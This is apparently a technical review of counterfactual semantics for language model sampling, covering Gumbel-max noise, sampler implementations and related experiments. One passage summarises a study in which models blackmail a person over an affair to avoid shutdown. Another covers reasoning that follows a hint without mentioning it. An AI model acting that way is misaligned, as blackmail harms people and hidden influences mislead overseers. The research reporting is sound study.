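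In the three-token example, inverse transform sampling with the tokens in numerical order maps 0.375 to token 1 under the actual prompt. Under the alternative prompt, it maps every number below 0.4 to token 0, so the same seed gives token 0.

Real generators have far more states. In *Bug in torch.multinomial*, a post on PyTorch's user forum, Frank says the state of the library's generator on ordinary processors consists of 632 numbers of 32 bits each. Recording the state for each of 1,000 tokens would take 632,000 numbers, which is more than Chatzi and colleagues estimate but far fewer than the 100 million noise values. Other generators compute each number directly from a key and a counter, so a program can reproduce the noise for any position without generating the noise for earlier positions. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses such a generator in a fast sampler for graphics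 processors (GPUs).

### Tuesday and Wednesday

Beckers distinguishes two interpretations of a language model. Under the literal interpretation, the model is the deterministic program that runs on the machine, including its pseudorandom number generator and whatever sets the seed. Under the idealized interpretation, each token is truly random and follows the network's probabilities, however the software draws it.

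Beckers argues against the literal interpretation with the example of a system that takes its seed from the time at which it runs. On Tuesday, the system received a prompt and produced an output. Under the literal interpretation, what it would have produced for a different prompt can be entirely different from what it would have produced for that different prompt if it had also been Wednesday.

For example, suppose the toy generator's seed is 7 on Tuesday and 8 on Wednesday, and seed 8 leads to the number 0.6875. The actual prompt produces token 1 on both days, but the alternative prompt produces token 0 on Tuesday and token 2 on Wednesday. Beckers considers such details irrelevant to what people want to know, and concludes that literal answers are useful only for one exact implementation.

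A defender of the deterministic representation can treat the generator's output as noise and leave the clock out of the model. Pearl's guessing game likewise has a variable for how the coin landed but none for how it was tossed. If we change only the prompt, the noise stays the same and the day is irrelevant. Adding "and it was Wednesday" replaces the noise, so the question becomes one about a new run. Someone who doesn't know Wednesday's seed should then give token 2 its ordinary probability, 0.6. On this view, the example only illustrates the familiar difference between counterfactual and interventional questions.

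This reply still has a problem when the noise depends on the clock, because reusing the noise assumes that the prompt does not affect it. A longer prompt takes longer to type, so it reaches the server later and gets a different seed. If many requests share one generator, a prompt that takes longer to process can also delay the first draw until the generator has moved on. In these systems, a different prompt would have led to different noise, so holding the noise fixed is a second intervention. Without a complete record of the server, no one could predict the output for a different prompt better than by using the model's ordinary probabilities, which is the answer the simple semantics gives. The assumption is safer when each request has its own seed, chosen independently of the prompt.

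Beckers also appeals to how computer scientists interpret programs that make random choices, citing Kozen (1981). They usually adopt a denotational semantics, which treats probability distributions as basic parts of a program's meaning and ignores how a machine samples from them. This is a good precedent for leaving the generator out of a description of a language model, but it gives less support to the simple semantics. If a program's meaning is only a distribution of outputs for each input, it doesn't specify how a run on one input relates to a run on another, so the rule that the two runs are independent needs a separate argument.

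### Which method common software uses

Ruiz and colleagues describe inverse transform sampling as one common way to draw a token, and Beckers uses it to illustrate the literal interpretation. Several widely available programs use the race form of the Gumbel-max model instead.

One of them is PyTorch, whose "multinomial" function makes a single draw by dividing each probability p by an exponential random number E and returning the outcome with the largest result. This outcome wins the race because the outcome with the largest p/E also has the smallest E/p. In *Strange behavior with torch.multinomial and seeding of the random generator*, Frank confirmed this by running the function on four lists of probabilities, with five seeds each, and computing the race separately. The outcomes matched in all 20 cases.

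The user whose question prompted this test was surprised that one seed gave the same outcome for all four lists. Counterfactual stability explains the pattern. Across the five seeds, the outcome changed five times between one list and the next, and each time the old outcome's probability had fallen and the new one's had risen.

vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers, chooses among several methods. On Nvidia's GPUs it can pass the work to FlashInfer, a library whose routine for top-k and top-p sampling uses rejection sampling. In outline, this routine draws a candidate token, checks whether it passes the cut-offs, and draws again if it doesn't. FlashInfer's developers built the method partly on inverse transform sampling.

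| Software and setting | Method |
|---|---|
| PyTorch, single draw | Race |
| vLLM, most ordinary processors | Gumbel-max |
| vLLM, Nvidia GPUs, no cut-offs | Race |
| vLLM, Nvidia GPUs, cut-offs, no request with its own seed | FlashInfer's rejection sampling, where available |
| vLLM, Nvidia GPUs, cut-offs, a request with its own seed | Race |
| FlashInfer, sampling from logits without cut-offs | Gumbel-max |

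Programmers have computational reasons to prefer Gumbel noise, apart from its use in counterfactuals. The program can choose a token in one pass, without computing any probabilities, because it only has to store the largest sum so far and its token. Ruiz and colleagues add the noise while the GPU is still computing the logits. In their tests with vLLM, this reduced the time per token by up to 19% for a small model and by much less for large ones.

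### Whether the Gumbel-max model is literal after all

Beckers objects that the Gumbel-max approach is neither literal nor idealized. It puts the sampling process into the causal model, as the literal interpretation does, but it also assumes that we can replace the sampler without changing the language model, as the idealized one does.

When the system already runs a race, the equations of Chatzi and colleagues describe the existing code, and the only addition is a record of the generator's states. The charge therefore fails for such a system. Hindsight Gumbel sampling also has a better justification here than the precedent from psychology, because it gives the correct probabilities for the noise when a race produced the text and the noise wasn't stored. In the three-token example, 15/23 is then the correct probability that the same program with the same noise would have produced token 2.

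But this depends on the installation, since the same network with the same weights may use a race on one server and rejection sampling on another. In vLLM, if one request in a batch has its own seed, the program moves the whole batch from FlashInfer to the race. One user's setting can therefore change the function that produces another user's token, without changing the probability of any token. This supports Beckers's view that people who ask what a language model would have written are not usually asking about the sampling code.

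Running code also departs from ideal Gumbel noise. On ordinary processors, vLLM generates all the noise for one draw from a seed with about two billion possible values, so the noise for different tokens isn't fully independent. A code change by tianyu-z (2026), in *[BUG] Fix FP64 Gumbel precision coverage*, addresses a loss of precision on GPUs, where 32-bit exponential noise never fell below about 0.00000006. This prevents very improbable tokens from being chosen. In a test with 262,144 tokens, each about 800 million times less likely than the leading one, these tokens together should have been chosen in about 33 of 100,000 draws. They were chosen in none with 32-bit noise and in 32 with 64-bit noise. Recorded states reproduce the actual noise, including its flaws, whereas hindsight sampling assumes ideal noise.

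The same seed can also give different results in different software versions. Frank, in *Odd result using multinomial num_samples 1 vs larger sizes*, found that a single draw from 27 outcomes gave outcome 13 in PyTorch 1.13.1 and outcome 10 in version 2.0.0. In another test, both versions matched the intended frequencies over six million draws. The different results probably come from a change described in PyTorch's *Replacement is irrelevant for 1-sample multinomial*, which moved single draws on CPUs to a separate code path that GPUs already used. The change was meant to speed up single draws, but in Frank's CPU tests they took about ten times as long in the new version.

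### Splitting the vocabulary and sharing the noise

Even two samplers that both use Gumbel noise can give different counterfactuals. Some models run on several GPUs, each of which computes the logits for part of the vocabulary. Ruiz and colleagues propose that each GPU draw a token from its own part and send that token with the part's total probability. A final draw then chooses one part. This gives every token its correct probability without the GPUs sending each other all their logits.

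To apply this to the three-token example, we can suppose that one GPU holds two of the tokens and another holds the third. The model produced token 1. The final draw is a race that uses its own noise.

| Tokens on the same GPU | Counterfactual probability of token 2 |
|---|---|
| All three | 15/23 (0.65) |
| 0 and 1 | 3/7 (0.43) |
| 0 and 2 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 6/7 (0.86) |

In the second row, the total for tokens 0 and 1 falls from 0.7 to 0.4, while token 2 rises from 0.3 to 0.6. A race between two options is stable, so token 2 wins again whenever it won before. Its extra 0.3 must come from the 0.7 of cases where the other GPU won, so it now wins 3/7 of those cases. With the split in the last row, the system is not stable, because a model that produced token 2 would switch to token 0 one time in seven. The answer therefore depends on how engineers divided the vocabulary, much as inverse transform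 sampling depends on how they numbered it.

Another shortcut in vLLM makes different prompts share noise. On one type of AMD chip, if no request has its own seed and there are no cut-offs, the program draws one list of exponential noise at each step and uses it for every request in the batch. If the two prompts of the three-token example ran in the same batch, they would produce the same token 56% of the time, compared with 30% if their noise were separate. An experiment can therefore measure how the outputs for two simultaneous prompts are linked, which is usually impossible. The result applies to a single past request only if that request would have kept its noise under a different prompt.

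### Cut-offs

Chatzi and colleagues warn that top-k and top-p sampling can break counterfactual stability even with Gumbel noise, for example when the sampler keeps only the two most probable of four tokens.

| Token | Original probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| D | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The model originally chose between A and B and produced B. After the change, the two most probable tokens are A and C, so B can no longer be sampled. A race with the original noise gives A about 34% of the time. Stability rules out this switch from B to A, because A became less likely and B became more likely.

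The violation disappears if we apply the definition to the probabilities that remain after the cut-off, because B's probability then falls to zero and stability allows any remaining token to replace it. Anyone who wants a stable sampler therefore has to specify whether "next-token distribution" means the network's own probabilities or those that remain after the cut-off. The choice matters little to users who want to keep the original wording, because the cut-off removes B either way.

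### Draft models

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose tokens for the large model to check. The large model accepts or replaces each proposed token using the maximal coupling rule described earlier, with the draft model's probabilities in place of those from the original prompt. A proposed token is therefore always kept if the large model gives it at least as much probability as the draft model did.

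The output follows the large model's probabilities exactly, but each token now depends on several random choices. According to tianyu-z, vLLM uses races to draw both the proposals and the replacements. Using a separate race at each stage is not the same as running one race over the large model's probabilities.

Suppose that in the three-token example the draft model gives each token a probability of 1/3 under both prompts, and that the output was token 1. In 5/6 of such cases, the draft model proposed token 1 and the large model accepted it. Under the alternative prompt, the large model would reject it, and the replacement would be token 2 with probability 0.8. In the remaining 1/6 of cases, the large model rejected token 0 or token 2, equally often, and under the alternative prompt it would accept either. Token 2 therefore has a counterfactual probability of 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/12 = 0.75. A different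 draft model could change this counterfactual probability without changing the probability of any output.

### Noise computed from the text

A developer can also compute the noise from the text, for example by deriving Gumbel noise from a secret key and the four preceding tokens. This is one way to watermark text, since anyone with the key can later check whether the chosen tokens tend to have high noise.

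With a fixed key, the prompt determines the output, as it does at a temperature of 0. The output looks random only to people who don't know the key. Running the system on another prompt shows exactly what it would have generated from that prompt, and the deterministic and nondeterministic representations agree.

When noise is tied to positions, an extra word causes a lasting shift. Noise computed from four tokens also avoids this problem, because it matches the original noise again as soon as the text repeats four tokens from the original. Where the four tokens differ, the noise is effectively unrelated, as in the model with sealed envelopes.

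### Batches and seeds

The batch effects that make replies vary at a temperature of 0 also occur at higher temperatures, where they can affect the noise as well as the logits. According to FlashInfer's documentation, the same seed can give different draws in different rows of a batch, because the row number helps determine the random numbers. The library also has a routine that computes log-probabilities identically whatever the batch, and vLLM has a setting intended to make results independent of the batch. Repeating a run exactly requires controlling both the rounding and the noise.

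Rounding seldom changes a token. It can do so only when, at a temperature of 0, the two highest logits are almost equal, or when the first two tokens in a race finish at almost the same time. But one changed token changes the distributions for the rest of the text.

A seed therefore reproduces the original noise only with the same software, hardware and sampling settings, and sometimes only in the same row of the batch. To reproduce the noise after a change in the middle of an output, the user also needs the random number generator's recorded state at that position.

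### What operators and users can control

People who run their own models can meet these requirements. vLLM accepts a separate generator for each request and lets its operator choose whether to report log-probabilities from before or after the cut-offs. Choosing the values from after the cut-offs also stops vLLM from using FlashInfer, which does not provide them, so the sampler runs a race on Nvidia's GPUs. The operator can then record the generator's states, or use hindsight sampling on texts that have no such record.

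Beckers notes that the Gumbel-max method requires access to the sampler, which rules out the most popular commercial models. A seed option would solve this only if the provider also kept the sampling code and the handling of batches fixed. Log-probabilities for a few likely tokens would not be enough for hindsight sampling either, because the token selected under the new prompt could be outside that list. The simple semantics avoids these obstacles because it only requires running the model on the new prompt.

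## What each representation is good for: the experiments

Some experiments with language models reuse the original noise, as the deterministic representation requires, while others run the model again with fresh draws. This choice affects measurements of how often two individual outputs match, or how much they differ, because those depend on how the outputs' random draws are related. With enough samples, it doesn't affect comparisons of average results for two prompts or two models, because both methods leave each one's distribution of outputs unchanged.

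### Keeping an edited text close to the original

Chatzi and colleagues first tested their method by having Llama 3 8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island but loses everyone she loves. They then renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. The new story departed from the original after a few words when the model used fresh noise, but with the recorded noise it stayed the same until Maeve sighted the island, and then she got a happy ending. When they instead deleted "trusty" from the description of the captain's ship, only the last few words changed.

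Their larger test used 2,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. Llama and a second model, Ministral-8B-Instruct, answered them. In each answer, the researchers replaced one random token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half. They regenerated everything after the change, once with fresh noise and once with the recorded noise. They then measured the edit distance between each result and the original, which is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. The average distance was smaller with the recorded noise for both models, including under top-k and top-p sampling, where stability can fail.

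They also repeated the test on Llama with inverse transform sampling. Reusing the random numbers again brought the texts closer to the originals than fresh draws did, but not as close as the Gumbel-max model did. Shared noise can therefore help even when the sampler isn't stable.

These results depend on shared noise, since the experiments compare it with fresh sampling. The experiments show that shared noise works for editing, but not that it reveals what the model would have written. The two samplers can produce different texts from the same edit, and a smaller edit distance doesn't make either one more correct.

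*Gumbel Machine* makes this closeness adjustable when rewriting student work at a different score. Its method multiplies the inferred noise by a number β before adding it to the new logits. When β is 0, the method always picks the most probable token, and higher values keep the text closer to the original. The main experiments used a β of 0.1 for summaries and 0.05 for essays.

The researchers measured similarity as one minus the edit distance, this time counted in characters. They also had a language model grade each rewrite and calculated how well its grades agreed with the intended scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows the results for Llama, with and without two stages of training on scored student writing.

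| Method | Similarity, summaries | Agreement, summaries | Similarity, essays | Agreement, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
| Prompt and inferred noise | 0.560 | 0.168 | 0.402 | 0.148 |
| Training, no inferred noise | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| Training and inferred noise | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

The better agreement comes from the training and the greater similarity from the noise. For summaries, the noise lowers agreement only slightly. For essays, it doubles the similarity of the trained model's rewrites but lowers their agreement by a third.

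Four teachers then made 200 comparisons between rewrites from the full method and rewrites from a simple request for minimal edits. They found the full method's rewrite more similar to the original in 64 cases and the other rewrite more similar in 39, with no difference in 97. They found no significant difference in how useful the rewrites were for teaching, but when they judged the full method's rewrite more similar, they usually found it more useful too.

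The noise in this application does not have to be real. The students did not write by adding Gumbel noise to logits, and the paper describes the Gumbel-max model as a modelling choice. Its method for inferring the noise is also approximate. If a model was certain to produce a token, seeing that token gives no information about its noise, so the inferred noise should be negative about 37% of the time, but the paper's method always makes it positive. This would matter for a claim about what caused the text, but a teacher can judge the rewrite by reading it.

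### Finding the side effects of changing a model

Researchers who alter a model usually want to change one fact or behaviour and nothing else. Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether alterations achieve this, using several pairs of original and altered models. For each pair, they gave the original model the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences and collected 500 continuations of up to 25 tokens. They inferred the noise that produced each continuation and used it to generate a counterfactual version from the altered model.

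The experiments covered three kinds of alteration. Knowledge editing changes a small part of the weights to replace one fact, such as the location of the Louvre or the native country of koalas. Steering changes the network's internal activity while it generates text, for example to make it more truthful. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of following instructions. Few of the Wikipedia sentences had anything to do with these changes, so a precise alteration should have left them almost unchanged. Knowledge editing came closest, with edit distances of about 10% to 15%. After instruction tuning, a sentence about an Egyptian weightlifter described him as a squash player instead.

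Shared noise has a clear advantage here because an unaltered model reproduces the sentence exactly, so any difference must come from the alteration. With fresh draws, even an unaltered model would usually continue a sentence differently. The size of the difference still depends on the sampler, and a single changed token can redirect the rest of the sentence. We could also detect side effects without any noise by running both models on the same text and comparing their next-token distributions. The paired sentences also show how small differences in probability accumulate.

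Beckers leaves changes to a model's parameters for future work. If we extend the nondeterministic representation by making the parameters a parent of every token, even a small change to them means resampling the whole text. We could then learn almost nothing about how precise the change was by comparing the original sentence with the new one.

Ravfogel and colleagues also examined 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, the Louvre was in Rome in 54.6% of the counterfactual versions and still in Paris in the rest. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope.

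Fresh runs are enough to measure how often the edited model outputs "Rome". They may give a higher rate than runs that reuse noise inferred from the original sentences, because all 75 of those sentences contained "Paris", and Gumbel noise inferred from a token makes that token more likely to appear again.

### Testing for bias

Chatzi and colleagues looked for bias in census data invented by language models. They asked each model three times for 50 fictional people, with attributes such as age, sex, race, occupation, income and education. After they removed people with no income, 114 people from Llama and 158 from Ministral remained. They then changed a person's sex or race and used the recorded noise to regenerate the attributes that followed.

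The experiments measured two effects of sex on income. For the total effect, every attribute after sex could change, including occupation. For the direct effect, all the other attributes before income stayed the same, and the model regenerated everything from income onwards. In Llama's data, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they were changed to women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they were changed to men. The original data hid this pattern because men and women had the same median income. The total effect varied more from person to person than the direct effect.

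Changing people's race also affected their education and occupation. In Ministral's data, education levels rose when race was changed from American Indian or Native Hawaiian to any other group, and fell when it was changed from Asian American to any other group. Changing race from Asian American to Black shifted occupations from science and technology towards the humanities.

Most of these conclusions require an intervention but not shared noise. Sampling with new noise after the same change would give the same average income over enough samples. With only 114 people, shared noise helps by removing some of the random variation.

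Unlike the difference in average income between groups, the number of incomes that stay the same depends on how the random draws are linked. Suppose a model treats the sexes alike, giving both men and women an income of $50,000 or $60,000 with equal probability. Changing each person's sex would leave every income unchanged under the Gumbel-max model, but would change about half of them with fresh draws.

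### Comparing models with fewer samples

Two identical copies of a model can get different scores on a test because their random draws differ. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the same random draws for all the models it compares. Identical copies then produce identical answers, and similar models often do too.

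Let R and R′ be the scores of two models on the same question, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a given question,

variance of R − R′ with separate noise = variance of R − R′ with shared noise + 2 Cov(R, R′),

where Cov(R, R′) is the covariance of the two scores under shared noise. It is positive if the models tend to be right, or wrong, with the same noise values. Sharing noise then makes the difference less variable and reduces the number of samples needed to estimate it.

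Suppose two models answer a yes/no question correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, using a counterfactually stable sampler.

| Result | Separate noise | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| Only the first right | 0.18 | 0 |
| Only the second right | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Both wrong | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The second model is better by 0.1 in both columns, but shared noise gives the same precision with a fifth as many samples. In a case this simple, an evaluator with access to the probabilities can compare them directly, without sampling. Shared noise is more useful for longer answers.

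Corvelo Benz and colleagues proved that shared noise lowers the variance for questions with two possible answers if the sampler is stable. They proved the same for longer lists of single-token answers if the sampler is Gumbel-max and the models are similar enough. They then tested Llama models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. On college computer science, sharing noise when comparing a one-billion-parameter model with a three-billion-parameter model took 40% fewer samples for the same error. For more similar models, the saving reached 75%. When the models were very different, their scores had almost no correlation and sharing noise made little difference. The method requires both models to use the same vocabulary.

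The saving requires shared noise, but the difference in average scores can be estimated without it. Using the same noise is a choice of experimental design, like giving both models the same questions, and requires no view about what a model would have written on a past occasion. Beckers accepts that the method is useful for this purpose, and adds that in all these case studies the possible answers are few enough to estimate probabilities by repeated runs. This is true of the multiple-choice questions and the right-or-wrong scores, but some of the tests also asked for programs or open-ended replies, which have too many possible texts to count.

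### Why rankings can disagree

Evaluators often compare models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge says a model's reply is better than another model's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that shared noise can change a ranking based on win rates, even with unlimited data. In their example, three models answer two questions, each with one good and one bad possible reply. If two models give equally good replies, neither wins.

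| Model | Good reply, question 1 | Good reply, question 2 | Average | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

With separate noise, C ranks first and A last. With shared noise, A ranks first, followed by C and B, the same order as their average quality. Corvelo Benz and colleagues therefore suggest that a model's advantage under the usual method may not be genuine.

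The difference remains even with unlimited data because the win rate ignores ties, not because of luck. With separate noise, two models that are about equally good still beat each other often, because one happens to produce a good reply when the other doesn't. With shared noise, most of these wins and losses become ties. A model's wins minus its losses are the same either way, so if a tie counts as half a win, A scores 0.504, C 0.500 and B 0.496 under both methods.

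Shared noise doesn't always favour the better model. Suppose one model always gives a good reply to the first question and never to the second, while two other identical models each give a good reply to either question 55% of the time. The first model has the lowest average quality, but with shared noise it has the highest win rate, 0.225 against 0.1375 for each of the others. With separate noise, the other two have the highest win rate, 0.261 each. Neither ranking is right in general, and it is better to account for ties.

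Counting ties as half a win removes the disagreement only when replies have two levels of quality. The three-token example shows what happens with three levels if we treat its two distributions as two models and assume that a higher-numbered token is a better reply. The model with probabilities 0.4, 0 and 0.6 beats the other as follows.

| Method | Wins | Losses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate noise | 42% | 28% | 14 points |
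| Shared noise, Gumbel-max | 30% | 14% | 16 points |
| Shared noise, inverse transform in numerical order | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

The margin depends on which sampler the evaluator picks if the models share noise, but only on the models' output probabilities if the noise is separate. Separate noise is also the better choice for predicting which model's reply users would prefer, because people choosing between two chat services will not get replies with shared noise. If each reply has its own numerical score, comparing average scores avoids the dependence on the sampler, and shared noise can still reduce the number of samples needed.

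In practice, the rankings differed only slightly. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared six Llama models on 500 open-ended questions, with ten runs each and GPT-4o as the judge. The two best were an eight-billion-parameter model and a version of it compressed to use less memory. With separate noise, their average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3% were too close to rank. With shared noise, the original was clearly ahead, with 36.7% against 35.6%. The other four models kept the same order. Sharing noise also produced 24% more ties between the top two, as the theory predicts for similar models.

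### When the same token means something else

In the example of the bear and the lion, reusing token noise makes a reckless choice more likely after a cautious one. Pona and colleagues propose a remedy called abstract counterfactuals. Their method first assigns the observed action to a category, such as cautious or courageous. It then infers which category the agent would have chosen in the new scene and picks an action from that category according to the model's ordinary probabilities.

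Suppose the agent is cautious 60% of the time when it meets the bear and 70% of the time when it meets the lion. In the lion scene, options 1 and 3 are cautious and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. Option 2, confronting the animal, has a probability of 0.3. If the choice of category is counterfactually stable, an agent that hid from the bear would certainly have been cautious with the lion. Option 1 then has a probability of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, option 3 about 0.29, and option 2 zero.

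In this example, caution carries over to the lion only if we add the assumption that noise affects the choice of category itself. In the paper's formulas, noise enters only when the method assigns an action to a category. If the action already determines its category, we learn nothing from that noise, and the formulas give the model's ordinary probabilities for the new scene.

Pona and colleagues compared their method with token noise in two writing tasks. In the first, they steered GPT2-XL from biographies of men towards biographies of women, using 250 examples. In the second, they changed the last word of a prompt taken from an online comment and checked whether the continuation expressed the same emotion. The table shows how often the most likely category changed.

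| Task and model | Token noise | Abstract counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Profession, GPT2-XL | 40% | 4% |
| Emotion, GPT2-XL | 32% | 2% |
| Emotion, Llama-3.2-1B | 37% | 5% |

In another version of the test, a second language model found the categories. Changes were then more frequent with abstract counterfactuals (12% to 41%), but still less frequent than with token noise.

The results show only that the method preserves the features it is meant to preserve. Whether it should preserve them depends on the question. Someone rewriting a biography may want to keep the profession, but someone checking whether gender steering also changes professions needs to let the profession vary, because holding it fixed would hide that side effect.

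The method draws many samples, which can take a lot of computation, and users have to choose suitable categories, but it doesn't need token noise or access to the sampler. It still belongs with the deterministic approaches because it treats the original choice as evidence about what the agent would have done in the other scene. Under the simple semantics, hiding from the bear is no evidence of how the same model would have responded to the lion.

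### Finding the steps that matter in a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Two recent studies investigate which steps affect the answer, using only fresh draws.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used a 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they ran the model 100 times from the point just before it, letting the model write a new sentence and continue to a final answer. They then selected the runs in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared their final answers with those of runs that kept the original sentence.

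They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)),

where p(a) is the probability of answer a without the original sentence and q(a) its probability with it. D is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If the sentence raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 80%, and there is only one wrong answer, D is about 0.22.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, had instead picked out calculations. Calculations can be necessary for the answer and still have little effect under resampling, because the model will usually carry them out once it has chosen a plan. Blocking the network's attention to individual sentences gave results that correlated only weakly with the resampling results (0.20 on average).

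*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a test in which a model discovers an affair and can use it for blackmail to avoid being shut down. For each of four models, the researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times from each sentence. Models often repeat an idea after it is removed, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence.

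This is evidence that the stated wish to survive did not cause the blackmail, although the wish could still influence the model without appearing in the text. The measure also uses only runs in which the idea never returned. These runs may differ from the others in other ways, because whether an idea returns depends on everything the model writes after the change.

Macar and colleagues also compared their own handwritten sentences with sentences the model had produced in the same context. Handwritten objections to blackmail had little effect, and the model often ignored them, but objections the model generated sometimes eliminated the blackmail. A researcher who inserts only handwritten text could therefore wrongly conclude that the written reasoning doesn't matter.

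In another experiment, they gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 reasoning texts that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the reasoning, and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the original reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, and this usually increased gradually. The hint had influenced many small steps in the reasoning, and its effect remained in the text.

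All these conclusions need only fresh sampling, because they concern how a sentence changes the probabilities of later answers, and the nondeterministic representation gives those probabilities directly. The studies answer interventional questions even where they use the word "counterfactual". When they keep the original sentence, they resample the text that follows it, whereas in Beckers's theory the actual continuation would stay the same. Resampling is right for their purpose because a single continuation cannot show how likely an answer was.

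Shared noise might reduce the number of runs needed, as it does when comparing models. The benefit would probably be small in long reasoning texts, because a replacement sentence of a different length shifts the later tokens, so they no longer line up with the original noise.

### Testing a model's explanations of itself

Models can also write counterfactual explanations of their own answers. For example, a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease might write that it would have predicted a low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. We can check this by starting a new conversation and giving the model the patient's description with the blood pressure changed to 110.

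In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran this check on seven models and six sets of tasks. In one case, Llama correctly answered 16 to an arithmetic problem, and they asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and Llama answered 26 when it solved it in a new conversation. On school mathematics problems, most models reached the target answer less than 10% of the time. They did better on most other tasks, but the results varied widely. Leaving the earlier conversation in view often changed the second answer, so using a new conversation is important for a fair test.

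An explanation can also pass this check without being informative. If a model changes every detail of a case, the new answer doesn't show which detail mattered. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether seven models could find the smallest change that would alter their answers. It used simplified data about income, house prices and heart disease, and ran each model on every possible combination of features to find where its answer changed.

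When the researchers asked for any counterfactual, the models usually succeeded but changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 set every feature to its maximum in 46% of its attempts to describe an expensive house. The models usually changed too little when the researchers asked for the smallest change, and the average success rate on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest effective change more than 32% of the time on any dataset. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

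Both studies ran most of their tests at a temperature of 0, where a single new run shows whether an explanation is correct. Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern at a temperature of 1. Beckers proposes extending the tests to positive temperatures, with the simple semantics as the standard. The tester would ask a model what it might have answered to a different prompt, then run that prompt repeatedly and compare the results with the model's description. This requires only fresh sampling, so anyone with access to the model can do it.

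Shared noise would make these explanations look worse because it favours keeping the output the same. Beckers therefore considers closeness the wrong aim here. Suppose a model rejects a loan application with probability 0.6, and changing one detail lowers this to 0.4. If the model rejected the application, the simple semantics gives approval a probability of 0.6 after the change. A stable sampler still approves in every case where the model would have approved before, which accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6. The other 0.2 comes from cases where the model would have rejected, so the probability of approval given the original rejection is 0.2/0.6, or one third.

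Someone studying how the model treats applications can use the rise in the approval rate from 40% to 60%. An applicant asking about one past decision may want the one-third probability instead, if the system used a stable sampler and would have kept the same noise. The 60% is misleading by itself because the original application already had a 40% chance of approval. A fresh run that ends in approval doesn't show that the changed detail made the difference, so a tester has to run both versions many times and compare the rates.
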